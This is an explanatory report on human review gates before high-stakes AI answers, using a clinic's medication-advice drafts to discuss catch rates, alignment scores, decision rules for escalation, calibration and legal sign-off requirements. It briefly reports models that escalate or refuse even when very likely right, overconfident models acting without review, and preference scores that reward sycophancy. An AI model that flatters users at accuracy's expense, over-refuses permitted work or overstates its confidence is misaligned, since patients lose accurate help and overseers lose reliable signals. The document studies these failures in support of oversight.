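# Human confirmation before high-stakes AI answers, and the use of confirmations and ratings in an alignment score

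## What a confirmation gate, a rating and an alignment score are

Many organisations that use AI systems to answer questions keep a person in the process. Some systems have a confirmation gate, a step that holds back an answer until somebody approves it. Many also ask afterwards whether the answer was good, and the reply, such as a thumbs-up or a number of stars, is a post-hoc rating. Developers can build an alignment score partly from these approvals and ratings. This is the usual name for a single number meant to summarise how far the system's answers are correct, safe and in the user's interest.

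### One question at a clinic

Hospitals already use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that a large Dutch academic hospital tried out in 2024. One language model sorted incoming messages into four categories: general questions, results, medications and paperwork. A second model, GPT-4, then drafted a reply using the message, standing instructions for its category, and details from the patient's record, such as age, allergies and medication list. The clinician saw the message and the draft, chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply, and had to review any draft before sending it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents the same choice between a draft and a blank reply as the general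 pattern.

Suppose a clinic runs a similar assistant, and a patient writes that she forgot yesterday's heart tablet and asks whether she should take two today. The assistant drafts a reply telling her to take two, which is wrong for her medicine.

The Dutch hospital had a clinician review every reply. A busier clinic might let replies about opening hours go out unread, and it would then need a trigger, the rule or classifier that decides which answers go to the gate. The rule can be based on subject matter, such as whether an answer gives individualised medical advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a diagnosis specific to the patient, or a recommendation (a treatment, test, referral or change of habits) tailored to the patient's needs. The tablet question clearly calls for such advice. Software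 for AI agents, which carry out actions as well as answering, uses other signals. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) mentions sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold.

A trigger can also be a trained classifier. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to flag conversations where the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation, and its least certain cases can go to a slower classifier that needs more. The researchers had GPT-4o score the stakes of each test conversation from 1 to 10 and dropped everything from 4 to 7, so the tests contain no borderline messages, and a clinic would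 surely get many of those. Such a probe also responds only to the stakes of a conversation and does not detect whether the answer is wrong.

The draft about the tablets goes to a reviewer, who approves, edits or rejects it at the gate. Two rates measure how well reviewers do this. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful answers they stop or correct, and the false-rejection rate is the share of good answers they stop. Either rate can change over time because people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation.

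Edits are harder to interpret than rejections. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues include an exchange about a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft advised the patient to wait until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician changed this to four weeks, named the test, and added what might follow if the value was high. The two texts don't show whether the clinician fixed an error or simply preferred more caution, so anyone counting corrections from such records has to decide.

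Suppose the reviewer corrects the reply about the tablets, and the patient receives it with a row of five stars underneath. Microsoft's design guidance *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* lists thumbs, stars, smiley faces, short questionnaires and free text as the common forms of rating. They can be used to evaluate the system, including for decisions about deployment, and to train it. Users have to start this kind of feedback themselves, and many may never do so. If users who rate differ from those who don't, the average rating is misleading, an error called nonresponse bias.

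The meaning of a rating also depends on who gives it. In some of the studies Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians judged the drafts, in one case with a thumbs up or down. In others, patients or laypeople were asked about the replies. A clinician who rates a draft is judging what the AI wrote, while our patient is rating what the clinician sent.

At the end of the month, the clinic computes its alignment score. The score might include the share of drafts that reviewers approved unchanged, the mean star rating, and grades from an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers against written criteria. To check these measures, the clinic can have pharmacists grade a random sample of answers. This audit is slow and expensive, so the sample will be small, but the clinic can use it to correct the other figures. It is still an open question whether the final score has construct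 validity, meaning that it measures alignment.

### Asking the patient and asking a professional

"Human confirmation" can mean two different arrangements. In a user confirmation, the assistant asks a patient whether she wants information on missed doses, or whether she understands that the reply may be wrong. In a professional review, a qualified person approves the draft before the patient sees any of it.

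A user confirmation can catch a misread question or an unwanted answer. The patient may also know things her record lacks, such as a second medicine she buys over the counter. But she asked because she did not know the right dose, so she can rarely tell when the dosing advice is wrong. Her click shows that she agreed to receive the answer and, at best, that she understood the warning.

Vedadi and colleagues built their system around professional review. The system, a version of Google's medical AI, AMIE, interviews the patient but withholds individualised advice, and a separate component checks each message for such advice. The system then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. At a convenient time, a physician reads both alongside the transcript, makes any necessary edits, and either authorises the message or opts for a follow-up consultation.

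A reviewer in that position can catch a wrong dose or a missing warning if the transcript or record contains the information needed to spot it. They will miss the over-the-counter medicine if the patient never mentioned it, and they will miss any misreading of the reply after it arrives. A person who reads replies one at a time will also struggle to notice a small fault spread across thousands of them, such as slightly worse advice to older patients. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns the detection of such faults to a separate layer of systemic oversight, in which people study the system's aggregate behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign it.

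Gaube and colleagues also separate the people who use an AI system to do a task from the people who oversee it. They define oversight as deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign the role and train whoever fills it. By that standard, a patient who clicks "I understand" is not an overseer. The clinician's role is less clear, because the clinician both uses the drafting tool and is the last check on it. In one of the paper's radiology examples, the doctor who reviews the AI's findings is a user, and the overseer is a senior colleague who audits the decisions. Elsewhere in the paper, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report is doing real-time oversight. A clinic would do well to say which role its reviewers have, since oversight implies training and time that a user may not be given.

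### High stakes

Whether an answer is high-stakes depends on how severe the harm from an error would be, whether anyone could reverse the harm, who would bear it, and whether the recipient could notice the error in time.

Most of this also appears in other lists. In its published constitution, Anthropic tells its Claude models to weigh how severe a harm is (including whether it can be reversed), how many people it affects, whether they consented, and how vulnerable they are. Who bears the harm matters partly because of consent. A patient who insists on an answer about her own tablets has accepted some risk for herself, but a father who clicks "continue" after asking about his daughter's tablets is accepting a risk to her.

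The criterion of whether the recipient could notice an error comes from safety engineering. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, in a guide to analysing how healthcare processes fail, defines a detectable hazard as one so obvious that people will discover it before it interferes with the task. An analyst using the accompanying *HFMEA Decision Tree* (2003) asks whether a hazard is likely and severe enough to need controlling, whether the step is a single point of weakness, whether an effective control already exists, and finally whether the hazard is so obvious that no control is warranted. For AI answers, this last question separates many of the errors that need a control from those that don't. A patient given the wrong opening hours will find the door locked and can return the next day. If she is given the wrong dose, the advice reads as smoothly as correct advice would, and she may act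 on it within a minute.

Likelihood is not among the four features, although both Anthropic and the Department of Veterans Affairs include it in their assessments. Keeping it separate seems clearer, because a better model makes wrong doses rarer without making any one of them less harmful. The decision to stop and ask depends on the stakes, the likelihood and the downsides of asking. For example, a patient who asks about today's tablet could be harmed by waiting two days for an answer. Anthropic's constitution similarly says that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe choice.

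### Three meanings of "alignment score"

No standard definition of the term exists, and published scores differ in what they measure as well as in how they measure it.

An alignment score can be a grade from an automated judge. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, show GPT-4o a question and a model's answer, and ask it to rate from 0 to 100 how well the answer is aligned with human values. They discard answers that a second judge scores below 50 for coherence, count answers below 30 for alignment as misaligned, and give every clear refusal 100. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, use Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and a scale from 0 to 10. The model they test has to complete 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including deception, power seeking and self-preservation. Both teams were testing whether narrow training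 had made a model broadly harmful. Their scales suit that purpose but would not suit a clinic, where, for example, an assistant that refused every patient would score 100 under Africa and Mani's rule.

The term can also mean an index, a weighted combination of several measures. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) defines a "Combined Alignment Score" as the mean of two rates: the share of responses to harmful prompts that are harmless, and the share of responses to ordinary prompts that are helpful. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) uses a different formula:

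(helpfulness + honesty − harmlessness) / 3

Here "harmlessness" counts safety violations, so lower is better. A flawless system, with 100% for helpfulness and honesty and 0% for violations, therefore scores only 66.7, while it would score 100 on the Combined Alignment Score. Both formulas also let a gain in one component offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. If the clinic adopted either one, harmful replies could rise by ten percentage points without changing the score, as long as helpfulness also rose by ten. Few clinicians would accept that trade, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell that it has happened.

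The third possibility is that the score measures user satisfaction. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) defines a "personalized alignment score" as the share of one user's criteria that an answer meets, with the criteria inferred from that user's history. An answer that meets four out of five criteria scores 0.8. This measures fit to a person's preferences, and a person can prefer to hear that two tablets are fine. Such a score can reward sycophancy, in which a model learns to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

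The form of a number also doesn't show which meaning applies. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) reports a score from −100 to 100 that a language model assigns after reading a conversation. The score is the model's estimate of how satisfied the user was, although it looks like a judge's grade of the answers.

### How the gate changes the ratings

Patients never rate a draft that a reviewer rejected, because they never see it. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let the assistant write 1,000 drafts, 100 of them wrong. Reviewers reject 60 of the wrong drafts and 45 of the 900 good ones, which makes a catch rate of 60% and a false-rejection rate of 5%. Patients then receive 895 replies, 40 of them wrong. The error rate was 10% among the drafts and is about 4.5% among the replies, and every star the clinic collects belongs to the replies. In general, if *e* is the error rate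 of the drafts, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, the error rate after the gate is

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

If the reviewers become more careful and catch 90 of the 100 wrong drafts, the error rate after the gate drops to about 1.2%. Ratings may go up, and the clinic may conclude that the model has improved when it has not changed. Edits also make ratings harder to interpret, because the patient is then rating a text written partly by the model and partly by the reviewer. Auditing a sample of drafts before review avoids this problem. Estimating the missing ratings for rejected drafts is harder, because reviewers do not reject drafts at random.

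Ratings can affect the gate in turn. A clinic might stop reviewing the categories that patients rate highly. That is sensible for opening hours, but for doses it would remove the check where patients cannot tell good advice from bad. The trigger also affects the reviewers, because the more drafts it sends them, the more likely they are to habituate, and the catch rate may fall.

### Kinds of evidence

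A clinic can use decision theory to work out when to ask for confirmation, but it has to get the catch rate, the harm from an error and the cost of a reviewer's time from other sources. Laws and professional rules establish what a clinic must do. Usage records show what its staff did, often in fine detail. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, for example, could time each reply in seconds from the hospital's audit log. A log entry shows that someone approved a draft, but not whether they read it carefully.

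To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which drafts are wrong, so they usually plant the errors. These experiments give clean comparisons between prompt designs, but participants know that no real patient will be harmed and may be more or less careful than they would be at work. Rating studies can show what users' ratings reflect by comparing them with another judgement of the same answers, usually an expert's, but the results are only as reliable as that judgement.

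Deployments have real patients and workloads, but the model, the instructions and the staff may all change in the same month, and for most replies nobody finds out whether the advice was right. Evidence from live use is also scarce. Most of the 23 studies in the review by Hu and colleagues used simulated settings, and the reviewers classed only one as a randomised controlled trial.

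## When asking for confirmation is worth its cost

A review helps when the reviewer stops a wrong answer, but it takes time, and sometimes the reviewer stops a good answer. Engineers have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, and their results lead to a simple rule for when a clinic should ask for confirmation.

### From Chow's reject option to a rule for the gate

Chow (1957) sought the best design for a machine that reads printed characters. The machine could name a character or reject it as unreadable, and Chow gave a weight to each kind of error, rejection and correct reading. A 1970 version of this approach is now known as Chow's rule. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2,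 where the machine answers whenever that probability is above 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

Chow also described how errors fall as rejections rise. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that earlier rejections remove more error than later ones. A clinic that can review only some of its drafts should therefore start with the least certain ones, at least if errors are equally harmful and equally easy to catch.

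Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, regardless of who handles the rejected case or how well. Research on "learning to defer" also accounts for the person's mistakes. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier together with a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or a human expert handles each case. If all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time on some type of question should keep those questions if the expert would be right only 75% of the time. The expert may also know things the model does not, and the designer can add a penalty for using the expert's time.

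In Mozannar and Sontag's setting, the expert answers from scratch. A reviewer at a confirmation gate accepts or rejects a finished draft, which they describe as the reverse of their problem. A single accuracy figure is not enough for this reviewer, because someone can be good at passing correct drafts and bad at stopping wrong ones.

The rule for a gate follows from comparing two expected values. Let *p* be the chance that the draft is wrong, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false-rejection rate. Let *L* be the loss if a wrong answer reaches the patient and *B* the benefit if a good one does, both compared with no answer at all. Let *c* now be the cost of a review, including the patient's wait. Without a review, the expected value of sending the draft is

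(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

With a review, only a share 1 − *f* of the good answers and 1 − *d* of the wrong ones get through, and the clinic pays *c* every time:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from asking. It is positive when

*p*·*d*·*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B*

The left side is the average harm the review prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the value of the good answers the reviewer wrongly stops. With a perfect reviewer (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0), the condition becomes *pL* > *c*, which is Chow's rule again.

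The derivation assumes that a stopped answer has no value to the patient. If the reviewer turns the wrong draft into a good reply, the patient gains *B* as well, and the left side becomes *p*·*d*·(*L* + *B*). This makes little difference when *L* is much larger than *B*.

### A worked example

Suppose 2% of the clinic's drafts about medicines are wrong, a wrong draft causes 1,000 euros of harm, and a good one is worth 20 euros. A review costs 3 euros, and reviewers wrongly stop 5% of good drafts. The right side of the rule is then 3 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 20 = 3.98 euros.

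If reviewers catch 60% of wrong drafts, the left side is 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 12, and asking is worthwhile. If they catch 13.6%, it is 2.72, and the clinic loses by asking. The break-even catch rate is 3.98 / 20, or about 0.2. These catch rates are illustrations, and a clinic would need experiments with planted errors to measure its own.

The catch rate also changes how likely an error must be before a review is worthwhile. With the other figures as above, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors is worth asking once the chance of an error is above about 0.7%. For a reviewer who catches 13.6%, the chance has to be above 2.9%. The rule therefore implies asking weaker reviewers less often.

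### Why asking less often can catch more

Suppose 20 of 1,000 such drafts are wrong. If the clinic asks for confirmation every time and its reviewers, worn down by the volume, catch 13.6% of the errors, they stop about 3 of the 20. If a good trigger instead picks out 50 drafts, including 16 of the wrong ones, and reviewers who see so few catch 60% of the errors, they stop about 10. The table adds two cases to separate the effect of the trigger from that of the higher catch rate.

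| Drafts reviewed | Catch rate | Wrong answers stopped | Cost of reviews and lost good answers | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 13.6% | 2.7 | 3,980 | −1,260 |
| All 1,000 | 60% | 12 | 3,980 | 8,020 |
| 50 chosen by the trigger | 13.6% | 2.2 | 184 | 1,992 |
| 50 chosen by the trigger | 60% | 9.6 | 184 | 9,416 |

The trigger turns a loss into a gain even if the catch rate stays at 13.6%, because the clinic pays for far fewer reviews. At that rate, though, it stops slightly fewer wrong answers than asking every time would. It stops more only if the catch rate rises above 17%.

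The link between how often the clinic asks and how much its reviewers catch is an assumption here, which related research makes plausible but does not establish. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume such a link in a simulation where a person's accuracy first rises and then falls as they handle more cases. They took the shape of the curve from the psychology of fatigue and did not measure it at a gate. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. In the clinic's terms, *f* went up, which is a different problem from a falling *d*. The figures also compare times of day rather than numbers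 of prompts.

A clinic with a fixed number of reviewer hours has to decide which drafts to review first. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue for ranking answers by more than the chance of an error. They multiply that chance by how correctable and how severe the error is, then divide by the cost of the review, which is close to comparing *p*·*d*·*L* with *c*. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. Both their ranking and one based on risk alone selected almost only wrong answers, but the available evidence could correct about 102 of the answers selected by their ranking, compared with about 43 for the risk-only ranking.

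No human reviewers took part, and Park and colleagues assigned the correctability scores themselves. Under their ranking, answers that overstated the scope of a claim got no reviews at that budget because they were hard to correct. Weighted by severity, more harm remained than under the risk-only ranking. A clinic that ranks by *p*·*d*·*L* should expect the same problem with severe errors that its reviewers rarely spot. Those errors need a different safeguard, such as an automatic check of the dose against the patient's record.

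### Estimating the chance that an answer is wrong

An audit gives the clinic an average value of *p*, but to choose which drafts to review, the clinic also needs a signal of the model's confidence in each one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A signal is calibrated if answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and a model can be well calibrated on one signal and badly on another.

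**Stated confidence** is the easiest signal to collect, because it needs only an extra line in the prompt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and graded them by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is zero, and someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser.

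Newer models still differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six flagship models 41 questions about a set of synthetic financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents present, GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 answers, and 17% were wrong. Asking for confirmation only when confidence was below 90 would have missed every one of those errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Its answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more had an average confidence of 94.5, and 94.8% were right.

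When Sánchez mixed in irrelevant documents, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. The grading software had marked some correct answers wrong, and a provisional rescoring lowered the share to about 50%. By either count, a system that asked for confirmation only when stated confidence was low would miss many errors.

Even badly calibrated confidence can be useful for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state the probability of success for each. On the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, the average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine (10.3%). Even so, a conjecture it settled had a higher stated probability than one it did not about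 71% of the time (the AUROC), compared with 50% for random ranking. Nine successes is a small sample, and predicting success before starting is different from judging a finished answer. Still, a clinic that can review 50 drafts a day needs only to rank them, though it would need accurate probabilities to apply the rule to each draft separately.

Developers can correct a model's probabilities afterwards using answers they already know to be right or wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes such a correction, then a way to choose a threshold that puts a statistical bound on the error rate among unreviewed answers. The correction cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives them all the same probability. It can only change, for example, 98% to 82% for every answer.

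The known answers also need to include some that the trigger would have let through. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a setting where feedback on a model's accuracy comes late and only for selected cases. Similarly, a clinic that checks only flagged drafts doesn't learn how accurate the others are, and auditing a random sample of drafts provides that information.

**Agreement between repeated samples** is another signal. The system answers the same question several times, and disagreement triggers a review. A common measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how spread out they are. It works poorly when the model repeats the same error. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment with fifteen samples per question in which semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88. When all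 the samples made the same mistake, its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. In another study the paper cites, gpt-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed.

Several other results also suggest that models can be consistently wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that over 68% of a group of confident errors by small open models persisted across ten resamplings. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions and got an AUROC of only 0.58. A medical case study in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models with higher self-consistency were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. Most of these models are small or old, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. But if a model has learned a wrong rule about missed tablets, it will probably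 give the same wrong advice ten times, and a trigger based on agreement won't flag it.

**Conformal prediction** turns such signals into a set of plausible answers. The developer takes questions with known answers, scores how badly each correct answer fits the model's output, and finds a cut-off that a chosen share of the correct answers meet, such as 90%. For a new question, the system keeps every candidate answer that meets the cut-off. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains that this set contains the true answer with the chosen probability, whatever the distribution of the data. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), the system accepts the model's answer if the set has exactly one member and otherwise passes the case to an expert. In *Prune 'n Predict* (2025), the system also accepts larger sets, which reduces deferrals but lowers accuracy.

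The guarantee covers only the average over all questions, including those that go to the expert. With 90% coverage of 1,000 questions, about 100 of the sets will not contain the correct answer. If 500 questions skip review because their sets have one member, and all 100 errors are among them, a fifth of the unreviewed answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that users need the probability of a correct answer *given that* the system answers, and develops a guarantee of that kind.

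The guarantee also requires new questions to be statistically similar to the calibration questions, or "exchangeable" with them. A new medicine or a change in the clinic's patients can violate this requirement. Free text is also difficult to handle because a correct reply can be worded in countless ways. Some methods count an answer as correct if it is "admissible" or follows from a reference answer, but an incomplete or misleading reply can meet that standard.

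### Estimating the loss, and what a faulty trigger does

To estimate *L*, a clinic can start from past incidents or ask clinicians what they would give up to avoid a particular error. The estimate must be proportional to how bad the error is. Many severity scales run from 1 to 3 or 1 to 5, and nothing ensures that a 3 is three times as bad as a 1. Park and colleagues accept that their score is an expected benefit only if the severity numbers are proportional in this way and losses add up, and they do not claim that either condition holds in practice.

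Clinics can't do this by hand for each message, so they have to use a stakes classifier. The classifier usually sorts conversations into high and low stakes, and the clinic then assigns one value of *L* to each group. These classifiers miss many high-stakes conversations when false alarms must be kept rare. With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best activation probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested found 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best prompted language model found 55%.

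Reviewers can't catch errors in high-stakes drafts that the classifier fails to flag. If the classifier flags 55% of high-stakes drafts and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in those drafts, the system catches about 33% of high-stakes errors, assuming that flagged and unflagged drafts are equally likely to be wrong. Better reviewers could raise this to 55% at most.

A 1% false-alarm rate may therefore be too strict for a clinic. In the worked example, reviewing a high-stakes draft at *d* = 0.6 gains about 8 on net, while reviewing a harmless one loses about 4. So the clinic should accept up to two extra false alarms for each extra high-stakes draft it finds, unless the additional reviews lower the catch rate.

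Miscalibration is harmful near the threshold, where it can change whether a draft is reviewed. Suppose the loss from an error, *L*, is 100 instead of 1,000, and the model states 98% confidence but is right 82% of the time, roughly the gap that Sánchez found for GPT-5.6-sol. Based on the stated confidence, *p*·*d*·*L* is 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2, well below the 3.82 cost of asking, so the draft goes out without review. Based on the actual accuracy, it is 0.18 × 0.6 × 100 = 10.8, so the clinic loses about 7 on average for each such draft by not asking. At *L* = 1,000, the same overconfidence would do no harm here because both calculations favor a review.

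DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a general version of this for a human who is always right. The best threshold is then one minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. The expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction, because an overconfident model acts too often and an underconfident one asks too often. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A clinic could set one threshold for medication replies and another for paperwork.

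DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested whether models can make the decision themselves. They gave eight models tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and asked each whether to act on its prediction or escalate it to a human. In 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its accuracy. The accuracy at which models switched from escalating to acting was estimated at 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which tended to escalate even when they were very likely to be right. GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when the researchers told it that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and gave it more room to reason. These models are no longer current, but the comparison is a good reason to tell a system explicitly how bad an error is relative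 to an escalation, and to test when it escalates.

### Asking the user, declining, or stating the uncertainty

The rule compares asking for a review with sending the draft as it is, but sometimes another option is better than both.

**A clarifying question** lowers *p* before the system commits to an answer. Suppose half of the clinic's wrong drafts happen because the patient didn't say which tablet she takes. If the assistant asks and she answers, *p* falls from 2% to 1%, which is worth about 10 in the example and takes none of the reviewer's time. Unlike a reply to "Do you want to continue?" in a user confirmation, her answer gives the system information it lacked. A clarifying question doesn't help when the patient's question was clear and the model is mistaken about the medicine.

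*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that language models rarely ask such questions, although the answers to many personal questions depend on the user's circumstances and values. The evidence that asking makes advice safer is weaker than it first appears. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) gave five models 100 scenarios about ending a relationship, having children, quitting a job, moving abroad or making a large investment, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. They conclude that the top models scored well because they often asked clarifying questions, and o4-mini does fit that description, with a safety score of 100% and six or more questions in 50.7% of its replies.

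The other models fit this pattern less well. GPT-4o scored 99.72% even though it asked no questions in 42.3% of its replies, and DeepSeek asked the most questions but came fourth of the five. The judge was also told to count open-ended questions as safe behaviour and firm instructions as unsafe. Claude 3.5 Haiku came last, partly for telling users to leave clearly abusive partners, which many people would call good advice. The study shows that models differ in how much they ask, but it cannot establish that questions make people safer, because its judge was told to reward them.

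**Abstention** means the system declines to answer. In the example, sending a draft without review has an expected value of 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −0.4, slightly worse than giving no answer. Review raises this to about 7.6 if reviewers catch 60% of errors, but lowers it to about −1.7 if they catch 13.6%. A clinic with weak reviewers would therefore do best to have the assistant decline and refer the patient to a pharmacist. This holds only if declining does no harm, and it may do considerable harm to a patient who must decide about today's tablet.

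A refusal is more useful if it explains what is missing. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, propose an "informed refusal", where a system that cannot settle on an answer lists the remaining options, the evidence it lacks and a question whose answer would decide between those options. A model also has to decline at the right times, and *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that current models may fail to use their stated confidence sensibly when deciding whether to abstain.

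**Stating the uncertainty** leaves the checking to the user. The patient can't judge the dose herself, but she can act on "I'm not sure about this medicine, so please call a pharmacist before taking a second tablet." This requires little of the clinic and lowers the expected loss to the extent that patients follow the advice. It works badly with an overconfident model, which will omit the warning from many of its wrong answers, and the patient may be reassured when she sees no warning.

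### Harms that nobody can price

The most serious objection to the rule is that it depends on *L*, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the costs used in such rules are usually unknown in practice. For everyday errors, a rough estimate may be enough. In the worked example, asking at *d* = 0.6 is worthwhile for any *L* above about 330, so the clinic's estimate of *L* could be off by a factor of three without changing the decision.

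The decision has no such margin when the risk is a rare catastrophe. Suppose an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a disaster. With the same costs and a 60% catch rate, the clinic should ask if the loss would be 10 million but not if it would be 1 million. Nobody can estimate the probability or the loss precisely enough to settle this, so anyone can choose numbers that produce the result they want.

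Rights raise a different difficulty. If an automated answer wrongly tells a woman that she has no claim to disability benefits, a formula can weigh her loss against a few minutes saved for each of many other applicants. Many people would reject that comparison even if the figures were exact, because they think she has a right to have a person decide.

The usual reply is that the clinic should list subjects that always go to a reviewer, such as doses for children or signs of suicidal intent, and use the calculation only for everything else. Some laws and professional rules already set such categories. A fixed list removes the temptation to adjust *L* until a review looks unnecessary, and it lets reviewers and patients see the policy in advance.

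Deciding which categories go on the list still requires a judgement about stakes, but people can make it openly and once rather than for each message. The catch rate matters as much as before, because a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors lets most of them through even when review is compulsory. A long list could lower the catch rate further. If every mention of a medicine requires review, routine repeat prescriptions fill the queue, and the reviewer may have little attention left for the child's dose.

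## Where human sign-off is required, and what usage records show

Legislators and AI companies have listed subjects that need a person's approval. Most of these rules state who must review what, but include much less about how well the reviewer must do it.

### Laws and company policies

The rule with the widest reach is *Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. In the European Commission's current text, it requires developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

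Article 14 requires human confirmation of individual results for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from this double check where it is considered disproportionate.

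*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's text, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. A reviewer who understands automation bias can still miss a wrong dose, but neither article sets a minimum rate for catching errors or requires anyone to measure that rate.

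Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic whose drafting assistant counts as a medical device could therefore remain outside both articles for years.

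Two American states and two AI companies have narrower rules that come closer to a gate:

| Rule | Who reviews | What they review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law on AI in therapy (2025) | A licensed professional | Treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations generated by AI | Before the therapist relies on them |
| California law on insurance denials (in force since January 2025) | A licensed physician or other competent health professional | Decisions to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | At the decision itself, which the professional must make |
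| Anthropic's usage policy (2025 version) | A qualified professional in the field | Advice and decisions that affect consumers in areas such as healthcare, law and finance | Before the advice goes out or the decision is final |
| OpenAI's usage policies (October 2025 version) | A licensed professional | Tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice | Not specified, beyond "appropriate involvement" |

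Besides requiring human sign-off, the Illinois law forbids therapists to let AI make therapeutic decisions independently or communicate therapeutically with clients. California's rule lets an insurer's software approve treatment without a physician, but not refuse treatment without one. This fits the decision rule in the previous section, because a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of care, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

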